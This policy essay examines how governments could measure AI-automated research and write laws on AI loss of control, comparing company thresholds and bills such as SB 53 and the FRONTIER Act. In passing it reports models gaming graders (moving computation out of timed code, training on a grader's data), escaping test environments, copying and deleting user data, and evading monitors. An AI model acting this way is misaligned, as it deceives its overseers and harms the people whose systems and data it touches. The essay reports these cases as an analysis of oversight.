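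Halting development is also a drastic response, so it is reasonable to want strong evidence first. OpenAI intends the Critical level as a second line of defence. It treats the High level as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and says that by then it will need to have made significant progress on the safety research and security that the Critical level requires. Comparing OpenAI's Critical level with Anthropic's only level is therefore a little unfair.

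But the only safeguard listed for the High level is better security, whereas a model that reaches High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. The gap between High and Critical is also wide. If the assistant in OpenAI's definition is as productive as the researcher it helps, the High level doubles research labour. With an exponent of 0.4, that raises the pace of progress by about a third, while the Critical level would take 56 times the labour. OpenAI's framework adds no further duty for self-improvement between the two levels, even when AI has doubled the pace of progress.

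The post suggests replacing the Critical level with a test score. OpenAI would halt when an independent body judged that a model's time horizon had passed two months. METR defines a model's time horizon as how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading machine-learning conference. The post calls the figure somewhat arbitrary, but outsiders could check it, and nobody would have to decide what a generation is. However, the score measures what a model can do alone, not the pace of research. A model might pass the threshold while a shortage of computing power held progress back, or AI might greatly speed up research before any model passed it.

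OpenAI could instead keep the fivefold pace as its threshold and define it more precisely by naming the tests that measure a generation's improvement, specifying how many months the pace must last, and letting an outside body decide whether the threshold has been met. Legislators could then require a halt only at that level and something less burdensome, such as an outside review, when the pace doubles. A twofold trigger would produce more false alarms, but each would lead to a review rather than a halt.

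## What happens when automated AI research is measured

Whatever cut-off a legislature chose, someone would have to show whether a model had crossed it. Developers and outside researchers have tried four kinds of evidence: tests on research tasks, surveys of staff who use a model, trend lines of AI progress, and trials in which a model attempts a whole research project. Anthropic explained its reasoning about its newest models in February, April and August 2026, and its confidence fell each time.

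### Task tests and their ceiling

In a typical task test, a model tries to make a training program run faster, and evaluators compare the result with what an expert could achieve in a stated number of hours. Anthropic used such tests only to rule out the danger. A model that cannot do a day's research engineering can hardly replace a researcher, but a pass shows very little, because the model might still be unable to run a project. The tests therefore stop being useful once models start passing them.

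By February, when Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, that had largely happened. The model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one of the company's internal suites. In another, which draws on scaled-down versions of Anthropic researchers' past projects, it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 cut-off for matching an entry-level researcher, which the suite's designer had set by judgement. Of the tests Anthropic listed, the model still struggled only with the hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public programming test, where it solved about 21 of the 45.

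A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that their results no longer distinguish them, which usually happens below 100 percent. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, treats SWE-bench as effectively saturated because Claude Mythos Preview scores 93.9 percent, and points out that every benchmark contains some errors. In ImageNet, a standard image recognition benchmark, about 6 percent of the validation labels are wrong or ambiguous, so a model could get a perfect score only by repeating the mistakes.

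A test with no top score can also stop being useful. Some of Anthropic's tasks measure how many times faster a program becomes, which has no upper limit. Anthropic published these results with Mythos Preview in April:

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | What an expert needs for a given score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a low-level program | 252× | 190× | 399× | 8 hours for 200×, 40 hours for 300× |
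| Speeding up language-model training | 17× | 34× | 52× | 4–8 hours for 4× |
| Forecasting (error, lower is better) | 5.7 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 40 hours for 5.3 |
| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 69% | 66% | 77% | 40 hours for 90% |

The models still score differently, but Mythos Preview has passed every mark in the table except the one for the compiler. Anthropic concluded that the suite was no longer evidence that its models were below the threshold, and did not use the results in its decision.

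Results also depend on the scaffold, the program that connects a model to its tools. With an experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 reached 427× on the first task instead of 190×. An expert would need less than a working day to reach 190× but more than a working week to reach 427×. A statute that set a cut-off of 300× would therefore also have to specify the scaffold.

Models also find ways to score well without doing the work. In the language-model task, Mythos Preview moved the computation outside the timed part of the program. In the forecasting task, it found the data the grader would use and trained on it. Anthropic threw out runs with such problems and had people check the top scores. Outside testers have seen the same behaviour. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest in which three models tried to cut the time needed to train a small image classifier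 to 94 percent accuracy on one chip. Claude Fable 5 did best at the task and was also the best at exploiting gaps in the rules.

A developer can replace a saturated test with a harder one. For its August risk report, Anthropic used CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the root cause of problems that the company's staff have already solved. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report*, on thezvi, that Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent, Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent, and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8 percent. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 percent.

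CoBench has room to measure better models partly because Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably. The percentages therefore depend on that selection, and Model 2's score of 62.8 percent is not the share of a researcher's job that it can do. Diagnosing a problem that somebody has already solved is also easier to grade than deciding which problem to work on next, and probably easier to do.

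### The survey of 16 staff

Because Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's task tests, the company based its finding about the model mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. The survey asked whether three months of work on the model's scaffold and tools could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold. They said its main gaps were that it could not manage an ambiguous task by itself for a week and did not know the company well enough to weigh priorities. They estimated that the model raised their own productivity by 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent.

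METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, reports that five of the 16 first gave an answer other than "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic went back to those five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had a lower opinion of the model on reflection. One of the five never answered the question directly. In the original version of its review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a negative one. The correct count was 15 answers below 50 percent, some of them given after a follow-up, and one blank. METR dropped the objection from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

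The survey's lowest answer was "below 50 percent", so an employee who saw a 45 percent chance of replacing junior researchers within three months would have given the same answer as one who saw no chance. The result would also have been the same if all 16 employees had put the chance at 40 percent. A 40 percent chance would be a poor basis for calling the risk "very low", as Anthropic did.

METR also found problems with the survey's framing. Staff could see from the title which safety level was at stake and from the opening line that their answers would help rule it in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think that the company pressed them hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It also doubted that staff could judge such things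 accurately, given its experience running trials on AI and developers' productivity.

Better survey questions would fix only part of this. METR thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing the researchers. Progress might become much faster if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the overall direction, and even a perfect survey about drop-in replacements would not measure that speedup.

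Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. METR based its agreement on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated much of a dangerous field.

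A regulator deciding before release would not have had those months of public use, only the task tests, the survey and any outside tests it had commissioned. METR's review therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion but gives little support to requiring a regulator to reach such conclusions in advance.

Anthropic ran a similar survey of 18 staff for Mythos Preview. One thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of becoming one within three months. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations would lower these numbers, as they had with Opus 4.6, but did not hold any this time. The answers before any follow-up were similar for the two models, at five of 16 people (31 percent) for Opus 4.6 and five of 18 (28 percent) for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was plainly the better model, so a survey this small apparently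 cannot detect even a large improvement.

Staff surveys would probably be less reliable if a law depended on them. Anthropic's staff knew that their answers could affect which safeguards the company had to adopt. If their answers could also force the company to halt a project, employees would have more reason to doubt the model's abilities, and managers would have more reason to follow up with anyone who didn't.

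### A trend line with a bend in it

A trend line does not depend on anyone's opinion of the model. Anthropic combined about 300 models' results on hundreds of benchmarks into a single index, adapted from one published by Epoch AI. The statistical method, which is also used in school examinations, estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model on the same scale, so a model can get a score without taking every benchmark.

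Anthropic plotted its best models' scores on this index over time and fitted two straight lines, one to the earlier models and one to the later ones. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on which of three recent models Anthropic chose as the point where the slope changes. The company's threshold, roughly a doubling of the pace because of AI, falls within that range.

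The range is wide because there are few points to fit and most benchmarks are too easy to place Mythos Preview precisely. Saturated benchmarks therefore make trend lines less precise too. Anthropic also admits that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks would change the model's score.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found the same sensitivity in public data. Three of its four measures showed an acceleration around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth, based on a coding test called WeirdML V2, was best fitted by a single straight line. This may be because the test allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier data, so it might have missed an acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the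 start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reviewed the evidence after Mythos Preview and thought it was too early to tell.

Anthropic accepted that its own line had bent upwards, but gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace:

- The people who made the main advances told Anthropic that they had done so without significant help from AI. The company calls this its most direct evidence and also the evidence it is least able to share, because the advances are secret.
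- The line shows the effect of earlier models. Mythos Preview's own contribution will appear only in the models that it helps to build.
- Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculates that this speeds up progress by less than a factor of two.
- In the first weeks of use, staff reported several major discoveries by the model. When Anthropic looked into them, the contributions were real but smaller or different. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

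The calculation about productivity is the easiest to examine. Anthropic does not state how it converts productivity into progress, but it says that a doubling would take roughly ten times the gain it observed, or about 40-fold productivity. If progress varies with productivity to some fixed power, that power is

log 2 ÷ log 40 ≈ 0.19

and a fourfold gain in productivity speeds up progress by

4^0.19 ≈ 1.3

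or about 30 percent. If the power were 0.5, the same fourfold gain would give 4^0.5 = 2, exactly the doubling. The verdict therefore depends on whether the true figure is nearer to 0.2 or 0.5, which the conflicting studies of computing power as a bottleneck do not settle. The fourfold gain is itself an average of staff opinions, the kind of evidence that METR distrusts.

Simple counts of output are even worse measures of progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. An auditor could verify that figure from the company's records, but a company could ship eight times as much code while being four times as productive and making only 1.3 times as much progress.

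### Daily experience in place of a score

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was below the threshold mainly because the model, which the company had used heavily in its daily work, did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic describes this as a qualitative judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the safety policy. It writes that it is "inherently difficult to make its basis legible", because the model does so well on tasks that are clear enough to test.

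The company published some examples of failure instead. In one, a user asked whether Anthropic's own interface accepts two user messages in a row. The model gave two confident explanations that contradicted each other, and supported one with a line it recalled from outdated documentation. The user had to suggest testing it, and a single test showed that the interface did accept them. In another, the model had finished speeding up a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement. It described one result in its notes as "Pure grind — same code, lucky measurement".

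Nobody would leave a researcher who made these mistakes to work alone for a month, so they support Anthropic's view. But they are selected examples, and a regulator could not tell from them whether the model makes such mistakes in one session out of five or one out of 500, or how often human researchers make them. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights on an unpublished machine-learning task, compared with two for Opus 4.6. They thought an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to do as much. But they also found that Mythos Preview tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

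By August, Anthropic's position had become harder to support with measurements. A news report on the investing site Webull says that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, and that the company rated the risk from automated research "low", up from "very low" in February. Axios quotes Anthropic as "less confident" about Model 2 than in earlier reports because its most concrete task tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

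Model 2 also shows a weakness in the trend line. Mowshowitz reports that it was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index, or about a month of ordinary progress, although it beat Mythos 5 by more than 12 percentage points on CoBench. He guesses that Anthropic built it for internal work and did not work on many general skills. If he is right, a developer could make a much better research assistant without anything unusual appearing in the general trend line. A regulator that relied on the line could then miss a specialised research model, which is the kind it should want to notice.

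Evidence about other fields is thinner. Anthropic treats AI research as an early proxy for all automated research. METR thought this was probably right but needed an explicit argument. In August the company interviewed people who work in areas such as robotics and biotechnology, but its estimate of a 10 percent speed-up in robotics came from one person.

### Trials on research itself

Independent researchers have tried to test research ability more directly. *TasteVal* (October 2026) measures one part of it, how well a model designs experiments and draws conclusions from them. The model works on one of eight AI research problems by instructing a separate coding agent, which is the same for every model so that coding skill isn't mistaken for research skill. Twenty-four human experts worked on the problems under the same budgets.

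The best of 20 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, beat the experts when each had 40 hours on a graphics chip. *TasteVal* scores models by a compute multiplier, which reflects how much they get out of a given amount of computing. Across successive models, this multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14.0 months before that. The new rate is equivalent to growth by a factor of 16 a year, up from a factor of about 1.8.

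*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) came closest to real research. The researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each question. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The original papers' authors graded the agents' papers and rejected both.

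| Trial | What the model did | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TasteVal* | Designed and interpreted experiments on eight set problems | Experts with the same budget | Best model beat the experts |
| Outside test of Mythos Preview | Worked on an unpublished machine-learning task | Five key insights known to the testers | Four of five rediscovered |
| *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* | Pursued two open research questions | The authors' own unpublished papers | Both rejected |

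### Why the results point in different directions

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks were different. *TasteVal* gives a model the problem and a clear measure of success, so the model can try something, see its score and improve on it. *TasteVal* reports that progress so far has come from shallow or moderate optimisation rather than new ideas, that its tasks are easy to check, and that it does not test how well models choose problems. Anthropic cautions that the unpublished task on which Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five insights was also well defined, with clear and fairly quick feedback. The NeurIPS trial required new ideas and a sense of what would count as an answer, and the agents had no score to improve.

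The same pattern appears in the developers' own accounts. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes a model that carried out the later stages of another model's training from a fairly vague instruction. This is impressive engineering, but developers already understand such training well, so the model could succeed without inventing anything.

The comparison groups also differ, in a way that favours *TasteVal*'s models. Its experts had the same limited budget as the models and worked on problems somebody else had picked. The NeurIPS trial compared the agents with successful human work, which leaves out the many projects that human researchers abandon. A fairer comparison would give a second team of people the same question, money and six days, and they might fail as well. On the other hand, *TasteVal*'s best agent cost only about a thirtieth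 as much as the experts, and the study's designers think they could have got more out of the models.

Timing may also explain some of the difference. The NeurIPS trial appeared three months before *TasteVal*, and at the recent rate reported in *TasteVal*, models double their efficiency in that time. Newer agents might still have failed to write acceptable papers, because efficiency on set problems may not carry over to open questions. But with models improving this quickly, a regulator should not rely on a result that is five months old.

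The failures are also few. An agent that could succeed at half of all such projects would still fail two in a row a quarter of the time. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, two failures in two attempts are compatible with a success rate as high as 78 percent, while ten failures in ten attempts would lower that limit to about 26 percent. The authors called the rejections unambiguous and could explain what was missing, which makes the trial more informative than the count alone, but not enough to support a legal finding by itself.

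*TasteVal* covers only part of the work of research, but that part can affect the pace of the whole. If progress is limited by how many experiments a lab can run, a model that chooses them well has much the same effect as buying more computers. A conversion from labour productivity to progress, like the one Anthropic used in April, could leave out that gain. The true speed-up may therefore be higher than the calculation implies if *TasteVal*'s result carries over to large experiments. That is a big assumption, since every task in *TasteVal* runs on a single chip.

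### What a regulator could establish

On this evidence, a regulator could establish that leading models do most kinds of research engineering well and that developers rely on them heavily. It could also reasonably argue that the agents in the NeurIPS trial could not replace a developer's entire research staff, because they made no real progress on open questions, which are part of the job. A regulator can therefore test for a replacement threshold, at least while models keep failing. Developers have released stronger models since, so the regulator would have to repeat the trials regularly.

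A regulator could not establish whether AI had doubled the pace of progress, because progress has no agreed unit and no observable baseline. Anthropic has more information than any regulator is likely to get, and its answer still depends on interviews, an unexplained conversion and the impressions of its executives. A court could reasonably ask for stronger evidence before letting an official stop a company's work, and the company could reasonably reply that nobody can show the opposite either.

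Most cases would then depend on who had the burden of proof. If the regulator could act whenever a developer failed to rule out a doubling, it might well have had grounds to act in August, when Anthropic said that its most concrete tests had stopped registering improvements. If the regulator had to prove a doubling, it would probably act late. For example, if a developer produced a new model every three months and the regulator needed three new models to be confident that the trend had changed, it would take nine months to confirm a doubling. By then, AI would have made as much progress as it would have made in 18 months at the old pace.

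Some indicators would give earlier warning because they measure research inputs rather than outputs. METR recommended tracking algorithmic efficiency over time and spending on the inputs to AI research. A developer could also report what share of its experimental computing goes to experiments that AI systems proposed, and how their results compare with those of experiments its staff proposed. The records for this should already exist, and a sharp rise in that share would appear before the resulting models did.

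The share of decisions made by humans is another useful sign, though companies could easily count it in misleading ways. The Decoder reports that, according to Anthropic, humans now make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions in work between major changes of approach. That sounds close to the situation METR warned about, in which AI does the research and people only steer, but a count of decisions gives the choice of a file name as much weight as the choice of a research programme. If progress is less than twice as fast, either the few decisions left to people matter a great deal or a shortage of computing power is limiting progress. A regulator would want to know which, because a shortage can end quickly.

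The NeurIPS trial is probably the best design to build on for testing models. It took six days and cost thousands of dollars in computing, far less than training a leading model. A regulator could run ten such trials each quarter on new, unpublished questions and give some of the same questions to human teams for comparison. Each question works only once, because models trained after the paper appears may have been trained on the answer, so the regulator would need a steady supply from researchers willing to delay publication. It could also give each new model a test like *TasteVal*'s, since a measure that doubles every three months would show change long before a trend line did.

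Surveys could still help if someone other than the developer ran them. METR suggested neutral wording, a larger sample, and either letting respondents enter any percentage or adding an option such as "below 1 percent". A regulator could also make the survey anonymous and ask the same questions every quarter. Changes in the answers would then be informative even if staff were bad at judging the absolute level.

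When a regulator gets access to a model matters as much as which indicator it uses. Anthropic's staff were widely using an early version of Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before the company published its assessment. By August, Anthropic was making heavy internal use of Model 2, which has the highest CoBench score of the three models Mowshowitz lists, and had no plans to release it. A regulator whose powers began when a model went on sale would have had no chance to test Model 2.

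## How laws and bills name these hazards

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers even models that a developer has not released (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their most capable models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Several later American texts borrow the law's wording on loss of control.

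New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Amendments then brought its definitions close to California's, and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois had passed its own bill, SB 315, by June 2026, when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the state laws with a draft federal one. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act also binds companies that don't sign.

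Congress is considering several bills but has passed none. The oldest, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to put advanced models through a Department of Energy testing programme before release. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925, would give most of the work to the Commerce Department. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as a bipartisan bill, introduced on July 23 and pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9917, was introduced the same day and would have the Department of Homeland Security require companies to maintain the ability to shut down their AI systems.

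Anthropic (2026) set out its own proposal in June, in a document called *Advanced AI Framework*.

| Text | Status | Loss of control named? | Automated AI research named? | Capability or harm? | Internal use covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Yes, as evading control | No | Capabilities that could cause mass harm; most incidents count only if someone is hurt | Yes |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect January 2027 | Yes, much as in California | No | Much as in California | Yes |
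| EU Code of Practice | In use | Yes, as one of four main risks | Yes, as a capability that can lead to those risks | Capability, propensity and access, judged by the harm they could cause | Partly, since the AI Act mainly covers models on the market |
| FRONTIER Act | In committee | Yes, as evading control and as an incident | No | Harm for emergency orders, but not for most reports | Yes |
| H.R. 9917 | Introduced | Yes, with a definition | No | Neither, since certain conduct is enough | Not if the model is purely internal |
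| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Introduced | Yes, with a definition | Only as self-modification, in defining superintelligence | Neither, since the computing power used in training triggers the tests | Mostly not |
| Anthropic's framework | Proposal | Yes | Yes | Both | Yes |

Legislators have evidently had little trouble naming loss of control. The European code comes closest to describing what produces it. The code lists a model's capabilities, its propensities and its "affordances", such as access to tools, as separate sources of risk for developers to consider. The capabilities include self-replication and automating AI research. But the code sets no cut-offs. Each developer defines its own risk tiers and decides which to accept.

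SB 53 also lets developers set the cut-offs. A large developer must publish its thresholds and comply with its own framework, so the company policies on replication and automated research can gain some legal force in California. But a company may revise its framework as often as it likes if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the law would have let Anthropic make all its changes to the automated-research threshold.

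### Evading control and the harm trigger

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
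- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Evading control counts as a catastrophic risk only if it could foreseeably lead to mass casualties or enormous damage.

The definition concerns a risk, so the harm doesn't have to happen first, but someone still has to explain how it would follow. This is easier for a biological weapon, where the path from the model's help to 50 deaths is short, than for an escaped model, where the harm depends on what the model does next. OpenAI considered that part of the threat model for replication too immature to support a threshold. The law also doesn't specify how likely a harm must be before the risk is "material".

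The words "single incident" are also hard to apply when a model replicates itself. Suppose an escaped model copies itself onto servers at 1,000 companies and does $2 million of damage at each, for a total of $2 billion. If a court treats the whole spread as one incident, the damage is twice the $1 billion limit, but if it treats each break-in as a separate incident, each does only 0.2 percent of the damage needed to reach the limit.

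The item on evading control also adds less to the list than it seems to. An escaped model that killed 51 people would probably do so through a cyberattack or something resembling a crime, and the list already covers both. The item mainly adds accidents, such as an escaped model overloading a hospital's network while looking for computing power.

There is still a good case for the harm trigger. Without it, "evading control" might cover an agent that ignores an instruction to stop and finishes reformatting a spreadsheet. The figures also give legislators a level of severity they can understand and vote on, which is what Tucker wanted from a delegated goal. But the definition leaves out an escape that has become hard to reverse but has no obvious way to cause mass harm, and irreversibility is the best reason for listing replication.

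SB 53 sets a much lower threshold for incident reports. Developers must report an exfiltration of weights or a loss of control within 15 days, but only if it kills or physically injures at least one person. Claude Opus 4.7 copied a real company's user data and deleted records but injured nobody, so these clauses would probably not have required a report. The law also covers models that deceive their developers to get round monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Anthropic found no sign that its models had hidden anything.

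### Reporting an escape and stopping one

The FRONTIER Act copies most of California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the clause on evading control, but it drops the injury requirement for incident reports. A developer would have to report any exfiltration of a frontier model's weights, and any "loss of control of such model", within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. This would apply whether a thief or the model itself took the weights, and even if the model was used only inside the company.

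In a press release from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's leading supporters, Rep. Houchin argued for reporting by citing an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. Houchin said this kind of incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

The bill does not define loss of control, so a company would have to decide whether an agent that had strayed for an hour was reportable. The 72-hour deadline would start only once the company had noticed an incident, and Anthropic took seven months to find the January intrusion by Claude Opus 4.6. The bill would make large developers describe how they identify incidents, but it would not require them to search old transcripts, which is how Anthropic found its cases.

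The power to stop a model also depends on harm. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, but only on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The same 50-casualty and billion-dollar thresholds and single-incident requirement apply to that finding. After a confirmed escape, the company would have three days to report it, but the Secretary could not use this power without also showing that mass harm was a foreseeable result.

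It is unclear how much the word "imminent" narrows the power. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself a foreseeable and material chance of harm. Under a literal reading, any such chance that exists today is present, even if the harm is years away. But a court might well prefer the ordinary meaning of "imminent". If legislators intend the power only for emergencies, they should specify how soon the harm must be expected to occur.

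The Secretary could issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, after only a preliminary determination. The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it with a new finding. Apart from constitutional claims, courts could review only final orders, and could overturn one only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Anyone who broke an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, compared with $1 million a day for failing to report an incident.

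This power lets the government halt a model for several weeks on incomplete evidence, which deals with much of the burden-of-proof problem. But the government can use it only after somebody has connected the model to mass harm, which is much easier to do for weapons than for loss of control.

A report could lead indirectly to an order. The bill would make the largest developers hire a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. After an incident, the department could demand a new assessment, and an assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. In its regular assessments, the assessor would judge whether the company's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A private firm would then be making the kind of choice about values that Tucker reserved for elected politicians,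 such as weighing new medicines against possible deaths.

The bill would also let officials raise, but not lower, the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending that determine which companies are covered. If small models learn to replicate, as Zhou and Freeman expect, only Congress could extend the law to their developers. California's legislators at least acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies might pose a significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state might then need more legislation.

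### A definition without a harm trigger

H.R. 9917 defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include subverting a shutdown mechanism, altering safety restrictions and gaining access to its own weights without authorisation. The company would have 15 days to report such a case, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to shutting the system down.

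The bill separately lists other reportable incidents, including sabotaging a lawful shutdown, hiding a capability from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The damage threshold is a tenth of California's, and the conduct does not have to fit a list of weapons or crimes.

When it announced H.R. 9917, the Office of Rep. Lieu warned that powerful AI systems can "go rogue" or resist human intervention, but the bill's definition would also cover many mundane failures. An agent that misunderstands a request and solves the wrong problem is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which uses the same term, has a similar weakness because its definition includes a system that behaves contrary to its instructions. Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary would have to decide which of these failures warrant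 an order, with little guidance beyond proportionality. Removing the harm trigger makes it easier to cover escapes, but it gives officials much of the discretion that an enumerated mandate is supposed to withhold.

The bill also excludes anything that happens during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, or during "other structured testing". This is a large gap, because the break-ins of 2026 began as tests and the bill would probably not have covered them. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that a test with an open internet connection doesn't qualify, but the bill attaches no such condition to other structured testing.

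Kelley (2026) reported in August, in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, that Rep. Suhas Subramanyam wanted the bill to cover model containment after the Hugging Face break-in. He also wanted the committee to take up the bill in September.

H.R. 9917 covers companies only for technology that they offer to others and that brings in at least $500 million a year. The bill would therefore not cover Anthropic's unreleased Model 2, no matter how heavily Anthropic used it in its own research.

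### Anthropic's Enumerated Risks

Anthropic's framework lists four "Enumerated Risks". The last is automated research, but only "in key domains that could accelerate or amplify" the other three, which are biological weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control. This limit is sensible because the harm from automated research is indirect. It would exclude an AI system that designs better batteries, but probably very little AI research, because a better general-purpose model could amplify all three of the other risks.

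Developers would have to test for each Enumerated Risk, publish the results and report on the overall risk every six months. The reports would cover any internal model substantially riskier than those on sale. Anthropic's definition of a reportable incident is a compromise between California's and the FRONTIER Act's. A developer would have to report unauthorised exfiltration of weights even if nobody was hurt, but a loss of control only if it caused death or bodily injury.

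The framework then offers legislators several ways to limit the agency's discretion. One is to make the agency go to court for any remedy, with a fast track or temporary orders for imminent catastrophic risks. Another is "cabined discretion", under which the agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk. It would need one of four specific violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
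2. The independent evaluator was not sufficiently disinterested or qualified.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job well.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm in one of the four categories, even with safeguards.

This is about as narrow as a mandate can be. Officials would check whether other people had assessed the danger properly, and act if those people had found one. This addresses the fear of unelected regulators, but it would leave the judgement to private evaluators and the company itself, who are also unelected.

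METR's October review shows how the arrangement might fail. Under cabined discretion, an agency that shared METR's doubts about Anthropic's evidence could not act on them, because METR had still agreed that the risk was low. The agency's best option might be to argue that METR's review was fairly light and that METR had not had enough time or access.

Anthropic later circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16. According to The Next Web, the draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The June framework had listed court enforcement as one of several options and had suggested exploring licences for evaluators, which the draft did not require. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. On the evidence available in 2026, the government could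 hardly have shown a court that automated research posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The draft would also override some state laws. In June, Anthropic had written that Congress should do this only if it enacted a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. In response to criticism, the company called the draft's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

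### Three cases

Three cases help show how these texts differ. In the first, a model copies itself to an outside server and hurts nobody. In the second, AI doubles a company's pace of research. In the third, a model gives a customer expert help with a biological weapon. Assume that every text covers the company, that the company has kept the model's weights secret, and that none of this happens during a test.

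| Text | Model copies itself | Research pace doubles | Expert help with a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably no incident report | No specific duty | A listed risk, but no incident report until it causes mass harm |
| FRONTIER Act, reports | Report within 72 hours | No incident report | No incident report until it causes mass harm |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Only if mass harm is foreseeable | Only if mass harm is foreseeable | Probably available |
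| H.R. 9917 | Report within 15 days; possible shutdown | Nothing | Probably nothing until at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
| Anthropic's framework | Report within 15 days | Tests and published results | Tests and published results; remedies if an assessment finds a significant risk |

If a model copied itself onto an outside server, the government would learn of the escape under both federal bills, but probably not under California's law. The European code mentions self-exfiltration and gives developers five days to report a serious security breach of that kind. But an order to the developer does not stop the copy. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them, but not the owner of a hijacked server who has never heard of the model. Similarly, the shutdown switch in H.R. 9917 works only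 on systems the company runs. These powers could prevent a second escape, but the government would need other powers and a lot of technical help to deal with the first.

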